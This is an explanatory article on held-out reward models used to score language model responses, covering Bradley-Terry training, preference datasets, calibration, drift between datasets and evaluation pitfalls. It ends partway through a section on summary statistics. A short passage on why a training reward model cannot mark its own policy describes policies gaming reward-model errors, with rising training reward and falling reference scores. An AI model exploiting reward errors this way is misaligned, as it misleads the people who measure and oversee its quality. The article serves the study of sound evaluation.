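# Held-out reward models as automatic scorers of language model responses

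## What a held-out reward model is and why it is used to score responses

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for the kind of response people prefer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models mainly in training. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers can also keep a reward model out of the training and use it only to measure the result. They score the policy's responses to a set of test prompts and report the average. A reward model used this way is called a held-out reward model, or scorer, and it stands in for people who would otherwise compare the responses by hand.

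Researchers use held-out reward models in place of human judges mainly because of cost. Human comparisons can be expensive and slow to collect at scale (Yang, Klein and colleagues, *RLCD*, 2023), and evaluation needs many of them. For example, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new way of training policies and compared it with older ones. Its main results cover 18 policies, and its test set has about 4,700 prompts. Comparing every pair of policies on every prompt would take about 719,000 human judgements, and comparing each policy with one fixed baseline would still take about 80,000. The team had people compare responses to 100 prompts, and used GPT-4 and two reward models to evaluate responses to the full test set.

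### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as better. The Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset from the AI company Anthropic is a large collection of such pairs labeled by people.

To train a reward model on pairs of responses, developers start from an existing language model and give it a new output layer, or head, that returns a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the head starts with random weights on top of the same base model as the policy, and training adjusts all the weights together. The score is read at the last token of the response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how well a standard reward model works before that point. One built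 on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the better response in 90.3% of pairs when it had both full responses, but in 50.4%, about chance, when it had only the first half of each. A standard score therefore applies only to a complete response and gives no usable hint of where the response went wrong.

The link between scores and preferences is a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt the scores r1 and r2, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

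P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)).

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 0.7 gives about 67%, and a gap of 1.4 about 80%. Training minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the preferred response scores 0.7 higher than the other, the loss on the pair is about 0.40. If it scores 0.7 lower, the loss is about 1.10, so training adjusts the model most on the pairs it orders wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.9 has no meaning until it is compared with another score from the same reward model.

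One measure of how well a reward model has learned is preference accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. Accuracy depends on the test pairs as well as the model. Nikulkov trained reward models on different preference sets, and the one trained on HH reached 72.2% on unseen HH pairs. The one trained on Skywork reached 92.6% on unseen Skywork pairs but only 61.9% on HH.

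Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from how often people preferred each response. The researcher sorts the test pairs into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. Suppose a fifth of the pairs fall in a bin with an average prediction of 66%, and people preferred the first response in 61% of them. That bin adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the error. Calibration error can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, doubling every score preserves the order within each pair but raises a prediction of 67% to 80%.

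### How reward scores train a policy

Most training methods in this family use different procedures to maximize the same objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model the training began with. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, the algorithm adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats with fresh responses. Rejection sampling is simpler. It draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it. This method is also called best-of-n or RAFT, though best-of-n can also mean picking the top response at the time of use, without any training. RRHF uses the whole ranking of responses. Its loss grows when the policy gives a lower-scoring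 response more probability than a higher-scoring one, and a second term trains the policy to imitate the best response.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs only preference pairs. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, replacing the reward with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. DPO involves no reward model when the pairs come from human labellers, but Cheng and colleagues used responses that the policy had generated and a reward model had scored, so their DPO experiments also depended on a training reward model. They compared rejection sampling, RRHF and DPO, and left out PPO because its repeated sampling was too slow for their computing resources.

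### The 2023 set-up and two senses of "held out"

Cheng and colleagues split the cleaned HH training set of about 86,000 prompts. They used about 20,000 prompts and their preference pairs to train RM-Base, the baseline training reward model. From the other 66,000, they kept only the prompts. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, the training reward model scored them, and the scored responses became training data. The policies were Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA-7B, and a LLaMA-2-7B model that the team fine-tuned in the same way. To evaluate the finished policies, the team trained two more reward models and averaged their scores over responses to the HH test prompts.

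| Reward model | Role | Trained on | Preference accuracy on HH test pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Base | Training reward model | About 20,000 HH pairs | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| RM-Test | Scorer | All HH training pairs, about 86,000 | 72.34% | 0.010 |
| RM-All | Scorer | The same, plus WebGPT comparisons and GPT-4-LLM | 72.98% | 0.011 |

The scorers' accuracy of 72% is close to what Nikulkov got on HH in 2026 with a much newer base model, which suggests that the limit lies more in the HH labels than in LLaMA-7B. The scorers are clearly better than RM-Base, which ranks the wrong response higher in more than a third of the test pairs.

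The paper's proposed method also updates the training reward model while the policy trains, teaching it to score GPT-4's answers above the policy's own. Some of the 18 policies therefore trained against RM-Base and others against an altered reward model. Scores from different reward models have no common scale, so the team needed at least one fixed scorer to compare the policies.

A reward model can be held out in two senses. It is held out of the optimisation if its scores play no part in changing the policy, and held out by data if it was trained on preference pairs that neither the policy nor the training reward model ever used. RM-Test and RM-All are held out only in the first sense. Their training data include every pair used to train RM-Base, as well as the 66,000 prompts used to train the policies, with human-labelled responses that the policies never received. RM-All was also trained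 on preferences from outside this shared data. All three reward models, like Alpaca, started from LLaMA-7B.

Cheng and colleagues also measured accuracy on 10,000 pairs from the policies' part of the HH training set. RM-Base, which was not trained on these pairs, scored 63.18%, almost exactly its test accuracy. RM-Test scored 75.69% and RM-All 76.51%, each more than three points above its test accuracy, probably because both had trained on those pairs.

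Writers also use "held-out" to describe the prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an assistant, uses it this way when it plots a "held-out reward-model score" on prompts from the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, after training on prompts from HH. Scoring responses to new prompts tests whether a gain carries over to other questions, but it doesn't correct for the reward model's errors if the same model was used in training.

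### Why the training reward model cannot mark its own policy

Every reward model makes errors, and training against it reinforces responses that it scores too highly as well as those that are good. Suppose a policy writes four equally good responses to a prompt, and their scores differ only because the reward model is slightly wrong about each. Rejection sampling keeps the response with the most favourable error. A policy trained to imitate such choices will earn a higher average score from that reward model, although its responses are no better than before. Because the training reward would be expected to rise whether or not the policy improved, a rise is not enough to show improvement.

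In one training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the policy's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 under the reward model used to train it but fell from 803 to 502 under a separate reference model.

A held-out reward model should be kept out of the optimisation, and its errors should also differ from those of the training reward model. The policy's score on the held-out model can rise because the responses got better or because both reward models overrate the same things. The more the two models have in common, the more likely they are to share errors, and the weaker the evidence that a higher score reflects better responses.

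Separate scoring was in use before the Cheng paper. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used one reward model to rank candidate responses for training and another to score the results, "to avoid unfairness". Separate scoring is still normal practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers never to evaluate a system only with the reward model that trained it, and lists external reward models among the alternatives, along with human preferences and factual checks.

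Nikulkov's scorer came closer to being held out by data than that of Cheng and colleagues. He trained policies with PPO and scored them every ten steps with a different reward model, whose preference data overlapped only slightly with that of the training reward models. The 1,000 test prompts were also separate from the training prompts. However, the policy, the training reward models and the scorer all derive from Llama 3.1 8B. For the final comparison of two finished policies, he used an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to compare responses. This split makes sense because a reward model takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, while the judge is needed only once.

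Some recent work uses a language model judge instead of a second reward model. To test a way of editing reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) trains policies with the edited and original versions, then has Claude Sonnet 5 rate their responses to 100 held-out prompts from 1 to 10. Claude's ratings play no part in the editing or the training. Researchers also evaluate image generators with measures not used in training. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained image models on preferences about legible text and also checked them on three other measures. With one standard method, the text score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 while the other three scores fell. Reporting only the text score would have hidden those declines.

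Some experiments, mostly small ones, still score responses with the reward model used in training. *OR Else* (2026), which compares training algorithms on a one-billion-parameter model, reports the final score from the same frozen reward model that trained the policies. The paper contrasts this with the common practice of using independent judgements on held-out prompts. It says the scores can compare closely related algorithms under identical conditions but are not evidence that people would prefer the responses.

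## The preference sets and what each adds to a scorer

Training on preference pairs raises a scorer's scores for the kinds of response marked as better. Its judgements therefore depend on who wrote the responses in those pairs and who compared them. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, the scorers RM-Test and RM-All have the same base model and training settings. They differ only in that RM-All was also trained on WebGPT comparisons and GPT-4-LLM, so comparing them gives some idea of what those sets added.

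### Who wrote and who judged the pairs

Each HH item is a conversation between a user and an assistant language model, with two versions of the assistant's last reply. An annotator marked one version as chosen and the other as rejected. In the helpfulness part of the set, annotators chose the reply they found more helpful, and in the harmlessness part, they rejected the more harmful one. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, reports about 46,000 helpfulness pairs and 45,000 harmlessness pairs. Without the test pairs, 43,774 and 42,537 remain, and these roughly 86,000 pairs were used to train RM-Test.

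The two instructions can conflict. HH contains many red-teaming prompts, in which a person tries to get a harmful answer out of the assistant. During work on the 2023 scorers, about 5,000 of roughly 20,000 requests for GPT-4 to answer HH prompts failed because the dialogues violated OpenAI's content rules. A refusal may be the better reply to a red-teaming prompt but the worse reply to an ordinary question. The reward model has to learn both patterns from the text alone, since its input doesn't include the instruction the annotator followed.

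WebGPT comparisons cover a narrower task. For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what they found. About 98% of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit questions that call for long, simple explanations. Models wrote both answers in each pair, and people judged which was better overall or rated them equally good. Their instructions stressed relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy references. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons and released 19,600.

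The references limit how much of this applies to a chat assistant. WebGPT raters could check an answer against the sources it quoted, but the policies in the 2023 experiments had no web browser and no sources to quote. Part of what the raters judged is therefore missing from the responses that RM-All scores. The OpenAI team also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle false claims even with references.

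Peng, Li and colleagues built GPT-4-LLM for *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), using the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca training data, which a GPT-3 model had generated. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML, an instruction-following model from Meta, supplied the answers. GPT-4 then compared and rated all three models' answers, including its own.

| | HH | WebGPT comparisons | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
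| Prompts | Conversations with a user, many of them red-teaming | Questions, nearly all from ELI5 | 52,000 Alpaca instructions |
| Writers of the responses | An assistant language model | GPT-3 models with a web browser | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML |
| Judges | People | People | GPT-4 |
| Criterion | More helpful, or less harmful | Overall quality, with stress on relevance, coherence and references | Quality rating |
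| Size | About 91,000 pairs | About 19,600 pairs | At most three pairs per instruction |

### How ratings become pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss is computed from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so a developer has to convert GPT-4's ratings into pairs. If GPT-4 rates three answers to an instruction 9, 8 and 4 out of 10, the ratings yield three pairs: the first answer over the second, the first over the third, and the second over the third. If the ratings are 8, 8 and 4, only two pairs remain, because Cheng and colleagues remove pairs with equal scores.

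The conversion discards the size of the gap between the two ratings, so training treats a pair rated 9 and 8 the same as a pair rated 9 and 2. The reward model can still learn that some gaps are larger than others, but only indirectly, from how consistently one kind of response beats another across many pairs.

Removing ties also discards information. The *WebGPT* team kept them and gave each response a 50% chance of being the preferred one. For a score gap d, the loss on a tied pair is then

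loss = −½ log sigmoid(d) − ½ log sigmoid(−d),

which is lowest, at about 0.69, when the two scores are equal. A gap of 0.7 in either direction raises it to about 0.75. Ties therefore train a reward model to give equally good responses similar scores. RM-All never had this direct signal, although pairs with inconsistent labels can have a similar effect.

GPT-4-LLM's 52,000 instructions, with three answers each, could give 156,000 pairs. Cheng and colleagues report under 200,000 pairs in their general training data, which combines HH, WebGPT comparisons and GPT-4-LLM. HH and WebGPT comparisons account for about 105,000 of these, excluding test pairs, which leaves fewer than 95,000 for GPT-4-LLM. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall.

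GPT-4's own answers are likely to be the preferred ones in many of these pairs. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models, so any competent judge would often prefer its answers. It was also rating its own writing, and a model may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own. If GPT-4 ranked its own answer first for every instruction, that answer would be preferred in two of every three pairs.

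A reward model can lower its loss by recognising GPT-4's style as well as by recognising quality. Length is one possible cue. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) attributes disagreements between GPT-4 and human evaluators on some responses to GPT-4's tendency to favour long, detailed answers. A scorer trained on GPT-4's ratings could pick up the same tendency.

### The training recipe and the weight of each set

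The 2023 scorers use the earlier paper's training settings. Each is trained from LLaMA-7B for one epoch on the pairs, in batches of 64, with a learning rate of 1e-6 and a maximum input of 512 tokens. This gives RM-Test about 1,350 updates and RM-Base about 310.

When a conversation exceeds 512 tokens, the earlier recipe cuts tokens from the beginning to keep as much of the response as possible. The policies trained on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. If the scorers kept the 512-token limit at evaluation, they scored some replies without context that the policy had.

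Cheng and colleagues chose LLaMA-7B over Alpaca-7B, which is the same model fine-tuned on instructions and answers generated by GPT-3. They had expected Alpaca to do at least as well, but it was less accurate on all the test sets, most clearly when they trained on all three preference sets. They suggest that Alpaca may have overfitted to the GPT-3 data. They also tried adding a second loss that trains the model to reproduce the preferred response, but accuracy fell on every general test set as they gave this loss more weight.

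To combine several preference sets, the simplest method is to pool the pairs and shuffle them. This weights each set by its size. If set i has n_i pairs, the pool has N pairs, and L_i is the average loss on set i, the average loss on the pool is

L = (n_1/N) L_1 + (n_2/N) L_2 + (n_3/N) L_3.

Suppose GPT-4-LLM supplied one pair per instruction, or about 49,000 training pairs. HH would then have 56% of the weight in RM-All, GPT-4-LLM 32% and WebGPT comparisons 12%. However many pairs GPT-4-LLM supplied, the limit of 200,000 pairs means that HH had at least 43% and WebGPT comparisons at most 18%. If the team pooled the sets in this way, RM-All is still largely an HH scorer.

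A set's influence depends on the difficulty of its pairs as well as its size. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* that harder pairs typically produce larger gradients. This is because the Bradley-Terry loss scales each pair's gradient by one minus the probability the model gives to the correct order. That factor is 0.01 for a pair the model orders correctly with 99% confidence, and 0.5 for a pair on which it is undecided. The model soon learns an easy set, and most of the remaining updates then come from the other sets.

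### What the extra sets changed

On the HH test pairs, RM-All was 0.64 percentage points more accurate than RM-Test, or about 30 of the 4,664 pairs. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.65 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The gain would be statistically significant only if the two scorers ranked fewer than about 5% of the pairs differently. Their calibration errors are practically the same.

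The extra sets did make a difference in the earlier paper, where Cheng and colleagues trained reward models on HH alone and on all three sets, then tested them on pairs from each set. The larger mixture clearly raised accuracy on the WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM test pairs. With LLaMA-7B as the base, it raised HH accuracy only slightly, and the model took longer to reach that accuracy. Cheng and colleagues attribute the clear gains to the reward models having trained on pairs from the same two sets.

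RM-All is probably the better scorer for WebGPT-style questions and Alpaca-style instructions. The 2023 evaluation scored responses to HH prompts instead, and on those there is little evidence that RM-All is more accurate than RM-Test. The extra preference sets might still help RM-All score the policies' responses, which are in a newer style. HH accuracy doesn't measure this benefit because the HH test pairs contain replies from an older assistant.

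More HH data had a much larger effect. RM-Test, with a little over four times as many HH pairs as RM-Base, was 9.3 points more accurate. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since more pairs in a single epoch also mean more updates. In *WebGPT*, doubling the number of comparisons raised reward model accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling the number of parameters by roughly 0.4%. Both results suggest that a team with a fixed budget should first collect more pairs of the kind it wants to score.

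*Adversarial Preference Optimization* also contains a more direct test of pairs in which the preferred response comes from GPT-4. The team had GPT-4 answer the HH prompts used for RM-Base and paired its answers with the policy's own, always marking GPT-4's as better. (When GPT-4 gave no answer, the team used a prepared refusal or the preferred HH reply.) It then trained reward models with and without these pairs:

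| Training pairs | Preference accuracy on HH test pairs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 HH pairs (RM-Base) | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| HH pairs, with further training on HH only | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| HH pairs plus GPT-4 against the policy | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4 against the policy only | 56.58% | 0.167 |

A reward model trained only on the GPT-4 pairs was slightly better than chance at predicting human choices. Adding the pairs to human labels raised accuracy by almost four points but made the predicted probabilities less reliable. Extra training on HH gave no comparable gain in accuracy. GPT-4's answers therefore appear to be a useful supplement to human judgement but a poor replacement for it. The result may not carry over to GPT-4-LLM, where the prompts come from Alpaca and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote the preferred answer. There were also only 20,000 human-labelled pairs, which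 left more room for improvement than RM-Test had.

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* also tested how well general preference data prepares a reward model for a specialised task. The team had ChatGPT answer 13,000 Alpaca instructions in four roles: researcher, business manager, talk-show host and poet. For each role, they labelled the answer written in that role as better than the other three. Reward models trained only on these pairs reached an average accuracy of 77.89%. The average was 83.07% for models trained on HH beforehand and 82.16% for models trained on all three general sets beforehand. Training on HH evidently helped even with preferences built from ChatGPT's answers. Adding the other two sets did not raise the average further, but the model kept more of its HH accuracy during the specialised training.

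### A second case: the OpenAssistant scorers

OpenAssistant, an open-source chat assistant project, published a family of smaller reward models that other researchers have used as scorers. The model card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, gives accuracy on validation pairs from four sets: HH, WebGPT comparisons, a set of summaries compared by people, and a synthetic set of instruction answers involving the model GPT-J.

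| Model | WebGPT comparisons | Summaries | Synthetic GPT-J pairs | HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| electra-large | 59.30% | 68.66% | 99.85% | 54.33% |
| deberta-v3-base | 59.07% | 66.84% | 99.85% | 54.51% |
| deberta-v3-large | 61.13% | 72.23% | 99.94% | 55.62% |
| deberta-v3-large-v2 | 61.57% | 71.47% | 99.88% | 69.25% |
| deberta-v2-xxlarge | 58.67% | 73.27% | 99.77% | 66.74% |

HH accuracy rose from 55.62% to 69.25% between deberta-v3-large and its second version, likely because OpenAssistant added HH to the training data. The model card contradicts this, since it lists all four sets as training data for every model. But three of the five models score between 54% and 56% on HH, which is close to chance and hard to explain if they had trained on it, especially as they do far better on summaries.

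If that reading is right, the table is good evidence that preferences learned from one set transfer poorly to another. The first version ranked summaries with 72% accuracy but was close to chance on HH. The second version gained 13.6 points on HH but only 0.4 on WebGPT comparisons, and lost 0.8 on summaries. As in the LLaMA-7B experiments, each set improved the scorer mainly on its own kind of pair.

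Every model scores at least 99.77% in the synthetic column, including those that barely beat chance on HH. OpenAssistant suggests on the model card that a surface pattern in the pairs makes the better answer trivial to identify. For instance, if one model wrote all the preferred answers and a weaker one wrote all the rejected answers, a reward model could choose correctly by detecting which model wrote each answer. GPT-4-LLM could have the same problem because its answers come from three models of very different strength. High accuracy on its test pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model would rank two answers from the same policy or from two similar policies.

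Despite its high validation figure, the second version wasn't reliable on other machine-made data. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* used it as an automatic evaluator on three datasets. On the synthetic one, its judgements matched the known labels poorly while GPT-4's matched them closely, so the paper reports only GPT-4's judgements for that dataset.

### Shared reward and drift

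Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks two responses in the right order. Zeng and colleagues examined the reward values. They trained a separate reward model from the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on each of five preference sets: the helpful and harmless parts of HH, WebGPT comparisons, human comparisons of summaries, and OASST1, a set of OpenAssistant conversations. They then ran all five models on the same test pairs.

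On the harmless test pairs, the rewards from the model trained on harmless data shifted in one direction from the untrained model's, and the rewards from the other four models shifted in another. Those four models' reward distributions had similar shapes but quite different means and variances.

A constant shift cancels out in comparisons made with one reward model, but a difference in spread changes the predicted probabilities.

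To describe these differences, Zeng and colleagues split the reward into two parts. For a model trained on one set,

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + d(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r\* a shared reward that reflects what people value in general, and d the drift, which reflects the particular set. For a model trained on K sets,

r(x, y) = r\*(x, y) + λ_1 d_1(x, y) + … + λ_K d_K(x, y).

With simple pooling, the weight λ_i is set i's share of the pairs. If one set is much larger than the rest, the reward moves towards that set's preferences.

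The split separates two reasons for a high score. A response may be good by standards common to all the sets, or it may have features that raters favoured in only one of them. In these terms, RM-Test's scores contain the drift of HH, and RM-All's contain a blend of the drifts of HH, WebGPT comparisons and GPT-4-LLM. The split doesn't by itself establish that a shared reward exists, because the equation would hold for any function chosen as r\*, with the remainder counted as drift.

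Pooling should reduce drift if the sets' errors run in different directions, since the separate drifts partly cancel. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, whether pooling produced a better reward model depended on the size of the base model. They used 40,000 training samples from each of the five sets, repeating pairs from the smaller sets, and compared the pooled model with models trained on a single set. Each accuracy below is for test pairs from the set named in the first column.

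| Test set | Pythia-1.4B, trained on that set | Pythia-1.4B, pooled | LLaMA-2-7B, trained on that set | LLaMA-2-7B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 67.81% | 65.00% | 73.08% | 72.10% |
| Harmless | 69.07% | 64.57% | 74.84% | 72.70% |
| OASST1 | 62.43% | 60.13% | 63.58% | 64.62% |
| WebGPT comparisons | 65.70% | 66.00% | 67.07% | 71.95% |
| Summaries | 62.56% | 57.49% | 68.65% | 69.30% |

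The small model lost up to five points of accuracy on four of the five sets. The larger one lost one or two points on the HH sets and gained on the others, including almost five points on WebGPT comparisons. This is probably because the larger model had enough capacity to learn several kinds of preference at once. The two earlier cases also fit this explanation. The DeBERTa models, which are much smaller than LLaMA-7B, gained almost nothing on WebGPT comparisons from other data, and RM-All kept its accuracy on HH.

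Pooling worsened calibration at both model sizes. For LLaMA-2-7B, the average calibration error was 0.033 for models trained on single sets and 0.057 for the pooled model, although average accuracy rose slightly. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to "over-rewarding". The loss keeps falling as the score gap on a pair grows, and part of that growth comes from drift, so the model's scores become more extreme than the evidence supports. RM-All shows no such damage on HH, but its mixture had different extra sets and may have given HH more weight, so the two results don't contradict each other.

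Their remedy, called MORE, replaces the fixed weights with weights computed afresh for each batch. It takes the gradient g_i that each set produces at the reward model's last layer and chooses weights that add up to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_K g_K‖².

Suppose two sets produce perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3. MORE gives the first a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so the set with the larger gradient no longer dominates the update. The calculation requires little compute because it uses only the last layer.

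For LLaMA-2-7B, MORE halved the calibration error on HH, from 0.028 to 0.014, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.3%. The team then trained Alpaca-based policies by rejection sampling with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare their responses. The policy trained with MORE won 45% of the comparisons and lost 32%. So two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can lead to noticeably different results, though the team used only GPT-4 as a judge and only rejection sampling for training.

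When Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores of the five separately trained LLaMA-2-7B reward models, mean accuracy was 58.20%, compared with 70.13% for the single model trained on the pooled data. They take this as a sign that the preference sets conflict. Differences in score scale may also have contributed, since the model whose scores vary most has the most influence on a plain average.

### The source of the data in later reward models

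*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found a similar mix of shared and individual tendencies in seven open, finished reward models. Three came from OpenAssistant, and one, Starling, came from a project that used AI feedback. Yang had each model score every possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into a distribution over the answers, and compared it with the answers of real respondents. An alignment of 1 would be a perfect match.

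On PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on conversations with language models, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia. The choice of reward model made more difference than the demographic group. Some of this range may come only from the scale of the models' scores, because converting scores to distributions turns larger score gaps into more lopsided distributions.

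The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on a set of American opinion surveys. The models agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Reward models can therefore share a bias, and what Zeng and colleagues call the shared reward does not necessarily represent people in general.

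Even with newer preference data, a reward model's accuracy still depends on where its training data came from. The reward model that Nikulkov trained on Skywork in 2026 was about ten points less accurate on HH pairs than the one he trained on HH. For responses to HH prompts, a scorer trained on Skywork would predict the HH annotators' preferences less accurately than RM-Test did in 2023.

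## From single scores to a comparison between models

To compare two policies, a researcher chooses test prompts, samples responses from both policies, formats each prompt and response for the scorer, shortens inputs that are too long, runs the scorer and combines the scores. The scorer adds almost no randomness, because it returns the same number for the same text. Choices made in the other steps can change the measured gap between the policies, and sometimes which one scores higher.

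### Choosing prompts and sampling responses

Two policies can rank differently on different kinds of prompt. Song and colleagues tested their training method, PRO, on four parts of HH with 8,552 prompts in total. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRO averaged 55.35 and DPO averaged 52.75. But DPO led by 50.13 to 48.51 on one of the three helpfulness parts. The harmlessness prompts, where PRO led by 8.5 points, account for about 2.3 points of its 2.6-point overall lead. Without them, PRO would have led by about 0.4 points, and a larger share of prompts from the part where DPO did better could have reversed the ranking.

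The test prompts should also not be used to choose between versions of a policy. Song and colleagues drew their 280 validation samples from the test data, but these samples were only about 3% of it and probably made little difference.

Both policies then answer the same prompts under fixed settings. The most important setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how often a policy picks less probable words. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* uses an OpenAssistant reward model to compare two ways of revising an answer: PIT, which trains a model to revise, and Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise and rewrite its own answer. At a temperature of 1, PIT's share of wins on HH prompts was 3.7 percentage points larger than its share of losses. At 0.8, the two methods tied. With each method at its own best temperature, 0.4 for PIT and 0.8 for Self-Refine,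 PIT's lead was 9.2 points. Tuning the temperature for each method compares them fairly at their best, but the tuning should use separate prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the policy at that temperature is the subject of the study. Doing so makes the responses almost repeatable, but it alters the policy's behaviour and can make results vary more from prompt to prompt. In one of his examples, a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the variance of its expected score is 1/12. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance triples to 1/4.

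A limit on response length can favour one policy over another. Song and colleagues allowed at most 128 new tokens, or roughly 100 words. A policy that tends to write longer answers will be cut off mid-sentence more often, so its score will partly reflect the limit.

### Formatting and truncation

A reward model learns from text in a particular layout, called a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. OpenAssistant's model card shows the scorer taking the question and the answer as two separate strings. HH prompts often contain several turns, so a researcher using this scorer has to decide how to write the earlier turns into the question string. Inputs formatted differently from the training data can shift the scores.

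The shift matters most when it affects only one of the policies. For example, one policy may leave an end marker in the text or go on to write the user's next message, so that the scorer judges extra text for that policy alone. Researchers can avoid this by extracting the assistant's reply from every output and putting it into the scorer's own template. Some reward models compute the score from the last token, so a missing end marker also changes which token they use.

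Truncation can also affect the policies unequally, because a policy that writes longer responses loses more text wherever the cut falls. Cutting the earliest turns of a long conversation removes context, while cutting the end removes part of the response. Losing the end is probably worse, since a standard reward model's score is not very informative when based on only the first half of a response.

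Another option is to exclude long examples. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024) did this in *ICDPO*, which steers a policy with example responses in its prompt. They kept only HH examples with prompts of up to 320 tokens and responses of up to 128. This avoids most truncation, but the results apply only to fairly short conversations.

### What the scores can be compared with

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, any reward model r could be replaced by

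r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y. The loss would be exactly the same, even if c were 5 for one prompt and −20 for another. Training never determines this offset, so a score of zero doesn't mark the line between good and bad responses.

The offset is explicit in the equation behind DPO, which expresses the reward through the policy that would maximise it:

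r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π\* is the optimal policy, π₀ is the starting model, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses to the prompt. *ICDPO* uses only the first term to choose among several responses to one prompt, because Z(x) is the same for all of them.

If policies A and B answer the same n prompts, the offset cancels in the difference between their mean scores:

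mean difference = (1/n) Σ [r(x_i, A's response) − r(x_i, B's response)].

If they answer different prompts, it doesn't cancel. *ICDPO* reports mean scores from one scorer on HH prompts and on prompts from the synthetic GPT-J set:

| Policy | HH prompts | Synthetic GPT-J prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −36.54 | −121.85 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | −30.72 | −101.01 |
| Mistral-7B | −11.82 | 34.75 |

LLaMA-7B's lower score on the synthetic prompts does not show that its responses there were worse, since those prompts may have a lower offset. Comparing policies is more informative because a change in offset would move all three scores by the same amount. It therefore cannot explain why the gap between Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B grew from about 25 points to about 157. By the scorer's measure, their responses differed much more on the synthetic prompts.

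The same caution applies to the two halves of HH. The original HH replies average 24.23 on harmlessness prompts and −47.62 on helpfulness prompts, and the policies' scores mostly follow the same pattern. Song and colleagues suggest in *ICDPO* that helpful answers need more substantial content, while harmless ones may need only a change of style. Part of the gap could also be an arbitrary offset between the two sets of prompts, because Bradley-Terry training never compares responses to different prompts.

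Scores from different scorers can't be compared either, because each scorer has its own offsets and spread. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, for example, Cheng and colleagues report that Alpaca averages 1.246 on RM-All and 0.922 on RM-Test, but this doesn't mean that RM-All rates Alpaca more favourably. A gain of 0.3 may also be a larger improvement on one scorer than on the other. In principle, the sigmoid converts the difference between two scores from the same scorer into a preference probability, but this works only if the scorer is well calibrated and the published scores are on their original scale. The *ICDPO* scores probably aren't on their original scale, since a raw gap of 25 would make one response practically certain to be preferred.

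### Means, sigmoids and win rates

The simplest summary is the mean score, which Cheng and colleagues use. It reflects how much better one response is than another, but a few extreme scores can dominate it.

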